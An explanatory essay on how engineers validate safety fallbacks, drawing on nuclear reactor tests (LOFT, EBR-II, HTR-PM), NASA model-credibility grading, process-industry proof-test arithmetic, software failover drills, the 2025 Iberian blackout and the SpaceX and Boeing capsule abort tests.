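Calculations made before L2-5 agreed very well with the measured system pressure and peak temperature, the most important number. However, they did not include a wave of cooling that moved down from the top of the core, and they underestimated how fast water refilled the core. *Thermal Hydraulics of LOFT Large Break Experiments and its Simulations with DRUFAN-02* reports that another computer program matched the pressure, fluid density and flow out of the break well, but differed on cladding temperature, mainly because of multidimensional effects.

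### Two tests of passive safety in complete reactors

Engineers avoid the problem of scale if they can test the reactor itself. They have done this for some passive safety features, which rely on natural processes such as thermal expansion and convection instead of powered equipment.

EBR-II was an experimental reactor in Idaho, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to produce 62.5 MW of heat. On 3 April 1986 its operators ran two tests in which they prevented a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that normally stops a reactor. In one test they switched off the coolant pumps, and in the other they stopped the flow that carried heat away from the reactor's sodium pool. Both times the core warmed and its materials expanded, which slowed the chain reaction until the reactor shut itself down. Neither test damaged the core or the plant.

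According to *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987), the team began testing the plant's cooling in 1974 and developed its computer models closely alongside these tests. It then ran nineteen loss-of-flow tests without a scram, starting at 16.7% power in May 1985. After each one, it compared the measured temperatures with the predictions and resolved any differences before continuing.

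In the final sequence, which simulated a complete loss of AC power, the pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. The predicted peak cladding temperature, including an allowance for uncertainty, was 622°C at 50% power, 713°C at 70%, 774°C at 90% and 802°C at 100%. The predictions for 90% and 100% power exceeded the usual limit of 715°C for events expected during a plant's life. Before running those two tests, the team heated fuel in a furnace to learn how long it could last at higher temperatures, then confirmed the result by running a hot fuel assembly in the reactor until its cladding failed.

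Planchon and colleagues give the starting power of the last loss-of-flow test as 100% in one place and 95% in another. The coolant temperature measured near the top of an instrumented assembly in the core agreed well with the prediction, so the test confirmed the model at that assembly. The team relied on the model for the hottest fuel pin in the core, where the calculated upper value was 802°C.

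A one-line calculation was enough to predict the result of the other test that day. Nuclear engineers measure reactivity, the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or shrink, in units called dollars. Reducing EBR-II from full power to zero added 0.30 dollars of reactivity, and each degree Celsius of warming at the core's inlet removed about 0.0072 dollars. (This is converted from Planchon and colleagues' figure of 0.004 per degree Fahrenheit, because their own conversion to Celsius is mistaken.) The reactor should therefore have shut down once the inlet warmed by 0.30 ÷ 0.0072, or about 42°C. *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant* puts the actual rise at about 45°C.

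EBR-II is good evidence for both sides of the debate about integrated testing. Planchon and colleagues point out that the reactor's tests answered a common objection to passive safety, namely that nobody could prove it directly without risking serious damage to the reactor. They also found that simple calculations and small disturbances of the coolant's flow and temperature had reliably indicated how the reactor would behave at full power.

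The team also needed its models to make the full-power tests safe. Calculations showed that accidentally withdrawing a control rod during a loss-of-flow test could overheat the fuel, so the operators cut power to the motors that moved the rods. They also added a scram that would act if the core became too hot. These precautions were sensible, but they meant the tests did not cover a loss of flow combined with a control rod fault.

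Even a successful full-scale test needs a model, because the result can depend on details such as how quickly the pumps stop. The team had upgraded the pump controls to make them run down more slowly. With a run-down of 300 seconds from full power, the predicted peak was 672°C, 130 degrees lower than with a run-down of 95 seconds. Without a model to account for the difference, a single test with the slower run-down would have been a poor guide to a plant whose pumps stop faster.

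One model's good agreement with test results doesn't guarantee that another model of the same plant will agree as well. In a later exercise coordinated by the International Atomic Energy Agency, analysts used different computer programs to model one of the EBR-II loss-of-flow tests. *Analysis of the EBR-II SHRT-45R Unprotected Loss of Flow Experiment* reports errors of around 1% in the main nuclear quantities. But the calculation consistently overestimated the temperature of the coolant leaving the core, and the analysts could not easily explain why.

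China's HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong, is a commercial plant with two helium-cooled reactors. World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* reports that the operators tested one reactor on 13 August 2023 and the other on 1 September, each at 200 MW of heat. They cut the power to the helium blowers and feedwater pumps and isolated the steam generators. Heat then escaped from the core by conduction, radiation and natural convection, without any powered cooling.

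This is possible because the reactor produces little heat for its size. According to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, it generates about 3.2 MW per cubic metre, a thirtieth as much as a commercial pressurized water reactor. The fuel retains its radioactive contents up to about 1,620°C, and the designers intend it to stay below that temperature even in an accident.

*The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, shows several limits of the tests. The reactors scrammed, so the control rods helped to stop the chain reaction, whereas the operators at EBR-II had prevented a scram. The Shidaowan operators also controlled the helium pressure to protect the equipment. The tests confirmed that decay heat could escape passively, but they did not include a loss of helium. For that accident, GRS relies on calculations, which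 it says show that passive cooling would still be enough. Air or water could also enter the core and corrode its graphite, which GRS treats as separate hazards.

NucNet describes the reactors as running at full power, but they ran at 200 MW, which is 80% of their rated 250 MW. After long operation at the full rating, the decay heat would be about 25% higher, and engineers need a model to estimate how much hotter the core would become. GRS and Power Magazine report that the reactors cooled successfully, but not how closely their temperatures matched a forecast, so their accounts are better evidence for the design than for the accuracy of any model of it.

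Experiments at Japan's HTTR, a smaller helium-cooled reactor, cover part of what the Chinese tests left out. NEA's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027* describes three tests in which the operators stopped all the helium circulators with the reactivity control systems disabled, two at 9 MW and one at 30 MW. In one of the 9 MW tests, they also switched off the vessel's cooling system. JAEA, the Japanese agency that runs the reactor, reports a test without control rods or forced cooling in which the fuel stayed below its design limit of 1,600°C. Engineers are using the results to validate the programs that predict how larger reactors of this type would behave.

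### The objection from open systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Their examples come from groundwater and nuclear waste, but they present the principles behind the argument as general.

They first argue that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the answer, as in mathematics. Models of the physical world are open because their inputs come from incomplete measurements, which rest on further assumptions. If a prediction fails, modellers know that something is wrong but may not be able to tell what.

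A correct prediction doesn't prove that a model is correct either. Two errors in the model can cancel each other out. The L2-5 calculation may be an example, since it predicted the peak temperature accurately but was inaccurate about how the core refilled. Oreskes and colleagues also point out that different models can make the same prediction, so if a model predicts that the cladding will reach about 800°C and it does, the model may still be wrong.

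They also criticise calibration, in which modellers tune the inputs until the output matches the data. They call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy" and say that, in practice, models almost always need more tuning when new data arrive. They accept that successful predictions can confirm a model to a degree, and that the support grows with the number and diversity of the observations, but they reject the implication that such predictions show the model to be true.

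Part of this dispute is about words. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some modellers call validation essential while others call it impossible. Engineers who defend validation usually claim only that a model is good enough for a stated purpose. They reserve "verification" for checking that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that this kind of verification can reach a high degree of confidence and that validation is the main bottleneck. Oreskes and colleagues also accept that the closed mathematical parts of a model can be verified.

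How accurate a model must be depends on its stated purpose. An analyst of emergency cooling needs to know whether the cladding will stay below 1,204°C, not how every bubble in the core behaves. If the model predicts 805°C, an error of 100 degrees either way will not change the answer, so the model can support a decision even though it can't be verified. Physical tests can't provide complete verification either, because a fallback that works once may contain a fault that the test did not trigger. Anyone who rejects models for this reason would have to reject physical tests as well.

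The reply is weaker when the emergency lies outside the range of the tests, as it often does for a fallback. This problem is more serious for a waste repository, which must last for thousands of years, than for a large pipe break, whose critical phase lasts only minutes. Oreskes and colleagues warn that small errors in a model can grow over periods as long as a repository's lifetime. Experimenters can repeat the critical phase of a pipe break in loops of several sizes, and if the model predicts the results correctly in all of them, engineers have some reason to trust it at the next size up.

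Engineers have less reason to trust a model about events outside the physics it describes. An excellent model of heat transfer in the isolation condenser at Fukushima would not have helped if the modellers had assumed that the valves would stay open.

### How NASA grades a model's credibility

If confirmation is a matter of degree, people who rely on a model need a way to judge how well it has been confirmed. NASA developed a standard for this partly in response to the investigation of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements and a method for deciding how critical a model is, based on how much it influences a decision and how serious the consequences of that decision could be.

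The standard divides credibility into two assessments. The capability assessment covers the quality of the data behind the model, verification, validation, technical review and how the model's development was managed. The results assessment covers one particular use of the model, including whether that use is appropriate, where the inputs came from, how well the analysts have characterised the uncertainty, and how robust the results are. An excellent model can therefore receive a poor results assessment when it is used for something its developers never intended.

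Each factor receives a grade from 0 to 4. *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide from the software vendor Validas, describes level 0 as insufficient evidence. Level 4 for validation requires all of a model's outputs to compare favourably with data from the real system across its full operation. A model of a pipe break in a commercial reactor could hardly meet that requirement, because the relevant measurements come from test facilities such as Semiscale and LOFT. The EBR-II models came much closer, but only for the kinds of accident that the team had staged. ESRD, another software company, notes that NASA recommends plotting the grades on a spider chart, which keeps a low validation grade visible when all the others are high.

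When NASA asked its ten centres in 2008 whether they supported adopting the standard, five said no. According to slides from NASA (2010), the scale in the original version graded the results and the rigour of the work behind them, on the premise that more rigorous work generally produces more credible results. In the slides' words, the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". NASA (2025) has since revised the accompanying handbook and added guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

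The grades are also only a ranking. Level 4 is better than level 2, but that doesn't mean the model is twice as accurate, and nobody can convert a set of grades into a probability of failure on demand. A rigorous team can still overlook a phenomenon, as the LOFT analysts did when they failed to predict that the core would rewet early.

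## The case for exercising the fallback throughout its service life

The EBR-II tests showed how one reactor behaved in April 1986, with the pump controls it had then, but not how it would behave years later, after more wear and further equipment changes. Engineers who favour exercising fallbacks regularly see this as a weakness of every one-off test and every analysis. Seals harden, batteries lose capacity, technicians change settings, and the people who understood the fallback retire. The fallback's owners should therefore keep invoking it for as long as they rely on it or, better still, keep it in constant use.

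The argument for exercising a fallback throughout its service life addresses when to test but not how realistic each test should be. The tests that are easiest to repeat are often the least complete, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters.

### Proof tests in the process industry

Refineries and chemical plants depend on safety functions that may go years without being needed. A typical one has a pressure sensor, a controller, and a valve that cuts off the feed to a vessel when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for such functions, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industry. Both require proof tests, which are periodic tests during service to reveal hidden failures. Under IEC 61511, the tests must cover the whole function from sensor to valve, although operators may test the parts separately and at different intervals.

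A controller may automatically detect some failures, such as a broken sensor wire, and raise an alarm. Proof tests are for failures that give no such warning, such as a valve that has seized open.

The standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions with no more than one demand a year, the levels correspond to these average probabilities of failure on demand:

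| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The average depends on how often hidden failures occur and how long they last. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures and T the time between tests. Suppose a perfect test has just found the function working. The chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This chance climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. If a demand is equally likely at any moment, the average is half the peak:

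PFD ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

With 0.01 hidden failures a year and a perfect yearly test, the fallback's average probability of failure on demand is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range.

Real tests miss some failures. If the yearly test finds only 80% of them and the rest persist for the function's 20-year life, the detectable failures contribute 0.008 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.004 and the others contribute 0.002 × 20 ÷ 2 = 0.020. The total is 0.024, or about one failure in 42 demands instead of one in 200, which is only good enough for SIL 1.

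The 20-year average also obscures a steady rise in the probability of failure on demand. In the first year the probability averages 0.005, as before. It exceeds the SIL 2 limit of 0.01 after about three years and reaches about 0.043 in the twentieth year, even though the function may have passed every test.

Repeating the same test more often barely helps. Monthly tests would cut the first contribution to almost nothing but leave the second at 0.020. If the operators kept the yearly test and added a complete test every five years, the total would fall to 0.004 + 0.002 × 5 ÷ 2, or 0.009, which is back within SIL 2. Integrated testing therefore has a place in this third view, because only a more complete test can find the failures that routine tests miss.

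The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but old equipment may fail more often. The 80% is usually a judgement, since the failures that a test misses are hard to count. The formula also covers only random faults, not systematic ones. A valve too weak to close against full pressure, for example, will fail on every such demand, however often it closes in tests at low pressure. The standards therefore don't award a SIL on the probability alone, but also set requirements for redundancy and for avoiding systematic faults.

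Plant Services' *Take advantage of missed opportunities to validate critical systems* (2006), a trade article by a control engineer, gives examples of incomplete tests. The test button on an uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit that takes over when the mains fails, usually checks only the unit itself. Unplugging the unit also disconnects the ground and neutral references that help it monitor the mains, so the article recommends cutting the power upstream, at the circuit breaker. It adds that failing communication links are more likely to become noisy than to go silent, so unplugging a cable may be the wrong test. In the engineer's experience, plants often avoid testing because nobody wants to be responsible for an unexpected shutdown.

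### Testing a valve without closing it

Shutdown valves are particularly hard to test in service because closing one stops production. A partial-stroke test avoids this by moving the valve a short way, perhaps 10% or 20% of its travel, then reopening it. The test can reveal a seized valve or a faulty actuator (the device that moves the valve), but it can't show whether the valve would close completely or seal.

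Suppose a valve has an average of 0.01 hidden failures a year. A monthly partial stroke finds 60% of them, and a full closure once a year finds the rest. The average probability of failure on demand is then about 0.002. Without the partial strokes, it would be 0.005.

Operators may use this improvement to postpone full closures, which is reasonable up to a point. With two years between full closures, the figure is about 0.004, still better than with yearly closures alone. With five years, it is just over 0.01, so the valve is outside the SIL 2 range despite sixty tests between full closures.

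### Error handling and failover drills

Software doesn't wear out, but it contains a lot of code that runs only after something else has gone wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied what happens when this error-handling code runs. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. The designers had built all five to survive the failure of individual components.

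In 48 cases, all or most users lost their normal access to the system. Incorrect handling of non-fatal errors caused 92% of these catastrophes, compared with 25% of the other failures. In 35% of the catastrophes, the mistake was simple. The code ignored the error or only logged it, shut down the whole cluster for too broad a class of errors, or contained a reminder such as "TODO" instead of a response. One such reminder led to a failure on a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the user complained of having to log in to every machine to clear the stuck programs.

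In another 23% of the catastrophes, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed it. Together these groups make up the 58% of catastrophes that Yuan and colleagues say simple testing could have caught. They also found that unit tests, which check small pieces of software in isolation, could reproduce 77% of all the failures they studied.

These results show how dangerous unexercised code can be, but they mostly support running it once before release. A handler that contains only a reminder is defective from the first day, and one test would find the defect. The sample also excludes errors that the software handled correctly, because nobody reports those as failures. It therefore shows that faulty error handling contributes to most of the worst outcomes, but not how often error handling fails.

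Better evidence for repeated exercise comes from a failure at Slack, the workplace messaging company. In January 2024 one of its internal dashboard systems ran out of disk space and became impossible to repair. Slack's *Break Stuff on Purpose* explains that engineers tried to restore it from a backup, found that the newest copy was almost two years old, and could not restore even that. Slack permanently lost some dashboards. The engineers' written instructions were out of date, and they had received no alert that the backups were failing.

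After improving the backups, the team filled the disks of a development system to see whether it could recover. The restoration worked but took longer than the one-hour target. Some commands in the new instructions were hard to understand under pressure, and the drill also revealed missing firewall rules that nobody had been looking for. Reviewing the backup files alone would probably not have revealed either problem.

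Many companies hold similar drills for failover, which means moving work from a failed machine or site to another copy. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from failures* recommends repeating them periodically, for example every quarter, under different conditions such as software updates and heavy traffic, and preferably on a replica of the live system. Teams that test on the live system should have monitoring and a way to reverse the test ready.

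### Amazon's case against fallback code

Some Amazon engineers go further and argue that software should rarely have fallbacks. The engineer Jacob Gabrielson makes this case in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. On his blog, A Nickel's Worth (2019), he traces the argument to a 2006 internal document called "Modes Considered Harmful". He uses "fallback" to mean getting the same result through a different mechanism, as opposed to failing over to another copy of the same mechanism.

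His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which it looked up in a database. The database could not keep up, so engineers added a cache to each web server. If a cache failed, its server would fall back to querying the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database at once and overwhelmed it. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses around the world, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have kept customers from seeing shipping speeds.

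Gabrielson concludes that engineers usually gain more by making the normal system reliable than by adding a rarely used alternative. Where two mechanisms are worth having, he suggests running both all the time and choosing between their answers at random, so that a defect in either shows up quickly. His colleague Colm MacCárthaigh describes a related pattern, which he calls "constant work", that keeps a system's workload the same in normal and adverse conditions (essay reprinted in All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, 2023). For example, a program might always send duplicate requests, so a failure adds no load. If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson advises exercising it in live operation as often as possible.

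The 2001 outage is stronger evidence for removing bad fallbacks than for exercising them. AWS acknowledges that simulating the failure of a cache would not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when many caches failed together. Daily drills on one server at a time would have succeeded until the outage. Switching off every cache at once would have revealed the problem, but would also have brought down the website.

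Leaving out the fallback was also acceptable for shipping speeds because the page was still useful without them. A reactor cannot go without cooling, so even if its owners make the normal cooling more reliable, they still need a backup for when it fails.

### Fallbacks that cannot run continuously

Constant use works for some physical systems, including the dual-purpose generators that NREL found more reliable. But a launch escape system can't fire on every flight, and a shutdown valve that is always closed would keep the plant from operating. A burst disk works only once. For single-use devices, manufacturers can test samples from the same batch, but these tests don't check whether a technician has installed a particular device correctly.

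Restarting an electricity grid after a total blackout is another example. Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Black-start units can start without the grid, often because they are hydroelectric and need little power of their own. They supply a small area, called an island, which operators then enlarge and join to others. Testers can start one of these units on an ordinary day, but they can't reasonably black out a country to practise the remaining steps.

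Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, summarises its expert panel's final report, published in March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the recovery in more detail. Operators restarted the grid with black-start units in some areas and power from France and Morocco in others. Some units were difficult to start. Several islands (sections of the grid running separately) also failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalucía, and operators restored these regions from neighbouring areas. Uncontrollable solar and wind generators made islands unstable, and voice communications failed at distribution companies and power plants.

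Portugal's two black-start plants both failed at first and succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, the second almost five hours after the blackout (ENTSO-E, 2025). Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest's summary of the panel's earlier factual report. Portugal was still the first to restore its whole transmission grid, shortly after midnight, and Spain followed at about 4:00. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that people regarded this as an outstanding recovery for a failure of that size, so the fallback as a whole worked, although many of its parts failed at the first attempt.

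Much less is public about how these units performed in earlier tests. European grid rules already called for a black-start test at least every three years, but a unit can pass one without supplying an unstable island or coordinating with anyone else. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that the restoration process has never been tested in full. Red Eléctrica operates Spain's transmission grid.

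The written procedures had a similar gap. The *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) from CSN, Spain's nuclear safety regulator, found that operators had to repeat many restoration steps because the procedures assumed a local power cut rather than a nationwide one. At the Trillo nuclear plant, one external supply came back at 14:03 and failed four times before it returned for good at 20:28.

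The panel wants realistic tests of black starts and island operation to be mandatory every three years, along with joint training for grid operators, distribution companies and major grid users. Digital Substation adds that units should be retested after significant changes to their voltage regulators or protection systems. This fits the argument for regular exercise, since a successful test may no longer apply once the equipment has changed. But without the units' individual test records, nobody can tell whether more frequent starts would have prevented the failures. The repeated steps and unstable islands suggest a lack of realism at least as much as a lack of practice.

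CSN reports that during the same blackout, the emergency generators at all seven of Spain's nuclear reactors started and took their loads, except for one generator at Trillo. Another generator there took over automatically, and the failed one was not needed because the plant was shut down for refuelling. Grid power took between 5 and 15 hours to return, so the blackout also tested whether the plants could hold the safe condition for that long.

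Regular testing may explain the difference, and the good record of frequently tested generators at US nuclear plants supports that explanation, but those generators also had an easier task. A nuclear plant's generator supplies a known set of equipment in a fixed order, while a black-start unit may have to energize long transmission lines and towns with unpredictable demand.

### The harm that tests can do

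Critics object that every test has drawbacks. It can injure people, wear out equipment, take protection out of service, or leave it misconfigured. In 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged nuclear plants to reduce fast starts of cold diesel generators because the tests were ageing the engines prematurely. In Ma's study of nuclear plant generators, time out of service, partly for tests, accounted for about half of the probability of failure on demand. Tests have also left equipment misconfigured. For example, a technician who leaves a generator in manual mode after a test has disabled it.

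The formula for proof tests can include time out of service. If each test disables the function for a time d, this adds d/T to the probability of failure on demand:

PFD ≈ λT/2 + d/T

If the earlier function, with 0.01 hidden failures a year and a perfect test, is unavailable for eight hours during each test, yearly testing gives an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.006. Monthly testing gives 0.011, which is outside the SIL 2 range, and weekly testing gives 0.048, about eight times the yearly figure. The best interval is √(2d/λ), where d is the test duration and λ is the failure rate. Here that is about five months, which gives 0.004.

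This result depends on the plant running without protection during the test. Much of the penalty disappears if operators test the function just before a planned shutdown, as Plant Services recommends, or have another safeguard in place. Automated tests that last seconds make d very small, which is one reason frequent exercise suits software better than shutdown valves.

Changing the test interval does not reduce the risk from mistakes made during tests. If one test in 500 leaves the function disabled until the next test, the probability of failure on demand rises by 0.002, whatever the interval. More frequent tests find each mistake sooner, but they also introduce mistakes proportionally more often. Operators can reduce this risk by having a second person check the equipment after each test, or by adding an alarm that stays on while the function is disabled. Where a plant has two copies of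 a safety function, different technicians can test them on different days, so that one person's mistake is less likely to disable both.

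## How much a successful test proves

Engineers disagree about whether to rely more on a few real invocations of a fallback or on thousands of simulated ones. When NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, each company's capsule needed a way to escape from a failing rocket, and NASA accepted a different mix of integrated testing and modelling from each company.

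### NASA's abort requirement

NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) requires an abort, or escape, from the launch pad to have a 95% probability of success, with at least 90% confidence. The same requirement applies throughout the climb to orbit if the rocket loses thrust or can no longer control which way it points.

The escape system must meet the 95% figure, and the 90% is the strength of the evidence that it does, meaning that a system that falls short of 95% should have no more than a 10% chance of producing results good enough to pass.

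NASA requires verification by both tests and analysis, but it applies the 95% and 90% figures to a simulation. The tests establish how well the detection system, abort logic and abort hardware perform. The company then models the capsule's movement and rotation, and runs the model many times under randomly varied conditions (Monte Carlo simulation). In simulations of the climb to orbit, the rocket fails at random moments. Each run follows the capsule from the start of the abort until it lands or reaches a stable orbit. A run succeeds only if the capsule stays under control, avoids hitting the rocket, keeps within its limits for heat, structural loads and forces on the crew, and can land acceptably.

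The company must also divide the climb into periods of no more than 10 seconds and meet the target in each one, because a good average could hide a few seconds in which aborts would fail. In a nine-minute climb, for example, a capsule that failed in every abort during one 10-second period and succeeded in all the others would still average 98%.

NASA had relied on simulation for this purpose before. *Crew Exploration Vehicle Ascent Abort Coverage Analysis* (Abadie, Berndt and colleagues, 2007) used it to assess whether an earlier NASA crew vehicle could escape at every point between lift-off and orbit.

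The 2017 document separately requires the abort system to work at least 99.5% of the times it is activated. The company verifies this figure by calculation alone. NASA asks for more physical evidence on detection. The company must test every abort trigger with the flight software and with hardware representative of the real vehicle, which it can do without a launch.

The 95% target excludes the most violent failures, such as a rocket explosion. NASA covers those in a separate analysis of the risk of losing the crew. NASA also forbids the companies from relying on aborts to show that the vehicle can tolerate faults.

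### The SpaceX and Boeing tests

SpaceX planned two full abort tests, one from the launch pad and one in flight. Boeing planned only a pad test and used analysis to extend the results to aborts in flight. NASA's Jon Cowart said on the agency's podcast *Rocket Ranch* (2019) that both companies had included these plans in their contract proposals. NASA had endorsed Boeing's analytical methods and agreed that a pad test would provide enough data.

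SpaceX carried out its pad test in 2015. The capsule it first chose for the in-flight test exploded on the test stand in April 2019, so it used a different one when it flew the test on 19 January 2020. According to NASA (2020), SpaceX deliberately triggered the abort about a minute and a half after lift-off, near the point when air pressure on the vehicle is greatest. The rocket's engines shut down and the capsule's eight SuperDracos fired.

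Aviation Week reports that the capsule accelerated from about 1,900 to 2,400 km/h in seven seconds, subjecting two dummies on board to 3.3 times normal gravity. It coasted to a height of about 40 km, turned its heat shield forward, opened its parachutes and came down in the Atlantic about nine minutes after lift-off. All the major functions worked, but NASA still wanted two more parachute tests before letting astronauts fly.

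This flight realistically tested the escape itself, from separation to splashdown. But SpaceX had chosen the moment of the abort in advance, so the flight did not show whether the capsule would detect a failing rocket. Evidence for that had to come from the tests of the abort triggers.

Boeing ran its pad test on 4 November 2019 at White Sands in New Mexico, launching the capsule from a stand instead of a rocket. NASA said the preliminary results met its main objectives, and Boeing said the capsule's path was "right on top of pre-test predictions". But only two of the three main parachutes opened.

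Spaceflight Now's *Boeing identifies cause of chute malfunction, preps for Starliner launch* traces the fault to a misplaced pin. A small pilot parachute pulls out each of the capsule's three main parachutes, and a pin through a loop connects the two. On one of the three, workers had not put the pin through the loop, and a protective sheath hid the mistake. The pilot parachute opened but could not pull out the main one. The capsule still landed safely because two main parachutes are enough.

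Boeing had tested the parachute system before without any parachute problems, according to Aerospace America. When workers can make a connection incorrectly without noticing, many tests may still succeed because they usually make it correctly. After the failure, Boeing inspected all 18 linkages on its next capsule and considered adding pull tests, according to AmericaSpace's *Boeing Discloses Cause Of Starliner Parachute Anomaly* (2019).

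The fault is good evidence for testing complete vehicles, though it may have been more likely in the test than on a crewed flight. Kathy Lueders, who managed the programme for NASA, said the agency checks this kind of connection on flight vehicles but had not done so on the test vehicle. A trajectory simulation would not have found the problem with the pin. The modellers could have included a parachute that fails to open, but they would have had to supply the probability of that failure themselves.

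The case also shows that recording a test only as a success or a failure loses a lot of information. Boeing had one success in one attempt if success means a safe landing, but two in three if it means a parachute that opens. Similarly, Cowart said one engine had underperformed in SpaceX's 2015 pad test. He had not noticed this while watching, but it was obvious afterwards from the engine data.

### How many successes it takes

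Suppose that every test has the same probability p of success and that the results are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. To show that p is at least 95%, with 90% confidence, there must be enough tests that a system at exactly 95% would pass them all no more than 10% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.10, so n ≥ ln 0.10 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 44.9

A company would therefore need 45 successful aborts without a failure. If one failed, it would need 77 in total, with 76 successes.

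The same formula gives the strongest claim a single success can support. A system with a 10% chance of success would pass one test 10% of the time, so one success shows with 90% confidence only that p is at least 10%. Two successes raise this lower bound to about 32%. SpaceX's second test therefore raised its bound, but neither company's bound was close to 95%. Even 32% is generous to SpaceX, because its two tests took place under different conditions and the company had changed some of the escape system's valves after the 2019 explosion.

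More demanding claims require many more tests:

| Claim about failures on demand | Confidence | Tests required, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 in 20 | 90% | 45 |
| No more than 1 in 200 | 90% | 460 |
| No more than 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| No more than 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the process industry, so it is an ordinary target for a safety function.

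NASA's rule about 10-second periods makes physical proof even less practical. A nine-minute climb has 54 such periods, so at 45 aborts in each, a company would have to launch and abandon 2,430 rockets. A computer can easily simulate that many aborts, which is the strongest practical argument for simulation.

However, as with the 59 runs in reactor safety analysis, the confidence figure does not account for errors in the model. If a company makes 1,000 runs for one period, up to 40 can fail and the result will still meet NASA's target. With 100,000 runs, the company would know the model's success rate very precisely but might know no more about the capsule's.

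Real tests are therefore part of model validation. Cowart called this "anchoring the model", and said that a test can serve this purpose even if conditions differ slightly from the plan, because engineers can rerun the model with the actual conditions and compare the results. A flight test produces thousands of measurements of thrust, acceleration and position. A seriously wrong model would be unlikely to match them all, so Boeing's accurate prediction of the capsule's path is better evidence than the 10% lower bound suggests.

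That evidence is strongest for aborts like the one Boeing tested, which started from rest on the ground. Analysts had to extrapolate to aborts from a rocket at high speed, when the surrounding air pushes on the capsule much harder. SpaceX had measurements from a high-speed abort. John Mulholland, who ran Boeing's programme, told reporters that parachutes are hard to model with high confidence and that confidence in them comes largely from tests.

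Testing under unusually harsh conditions can also make one success count for more. If a capsule can escape when the air pressure is greatest, engineers have good reason to expect it to cope with lower pressures, so the January 2020 flight was more informative than a test at a random moment. Boeing made a similar point about its two working parachutes, which carried about 30% more load than usual because the service module was still attached. This reasoning applies only to the kind of stress that the test increased. For example, escaping at high air pressure is not a harsher test of whether a capsule can gain enough height for its parachutes to open, which is more difficult from the pad.

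### The limits of testing software

The problem is harder for software because engineers usually can't identify a harshest case to test. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 10, but a program that handles 20 messages correctly may fail on a particular sequence of 10. Two papers from 1993 examined how much testing can prove in this situation.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A computer that just met this requirement would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

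Butler and Finelli also examined a common way around the problem, combining several programs that different teams wrote separately. Suppose a system has three such programs and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if shared mistakes make two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent. They would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of a normal system and its fallback after a short period without a joint failure could make the same error.

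These results concern software in constant use, such as flight controls that process 10 or more inputs a second. Most fallbacks are used less often and so need less testing, as Butler and Finelli's figures illustrate. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program with the same one-in-a-billion target that receives one input a month would be expected to fail after 16 days of testing, instead of 1.14 million years. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to test, and that checking each answer also takes time.

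For a fallback with a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, the obstacle is often the time each test takes. The 2,995 tests would take five minutes at a tenth of a second each, about two days at a minute each, and four months at an hour each. A company could run enough tests to support the claim for a software shutdown command, but not for a launch escape. Even for the shutdown command, these tests cover only the response to a demand. They don't cover false alarms, which can occur at any time because the software that monitors for faults may run continuously.

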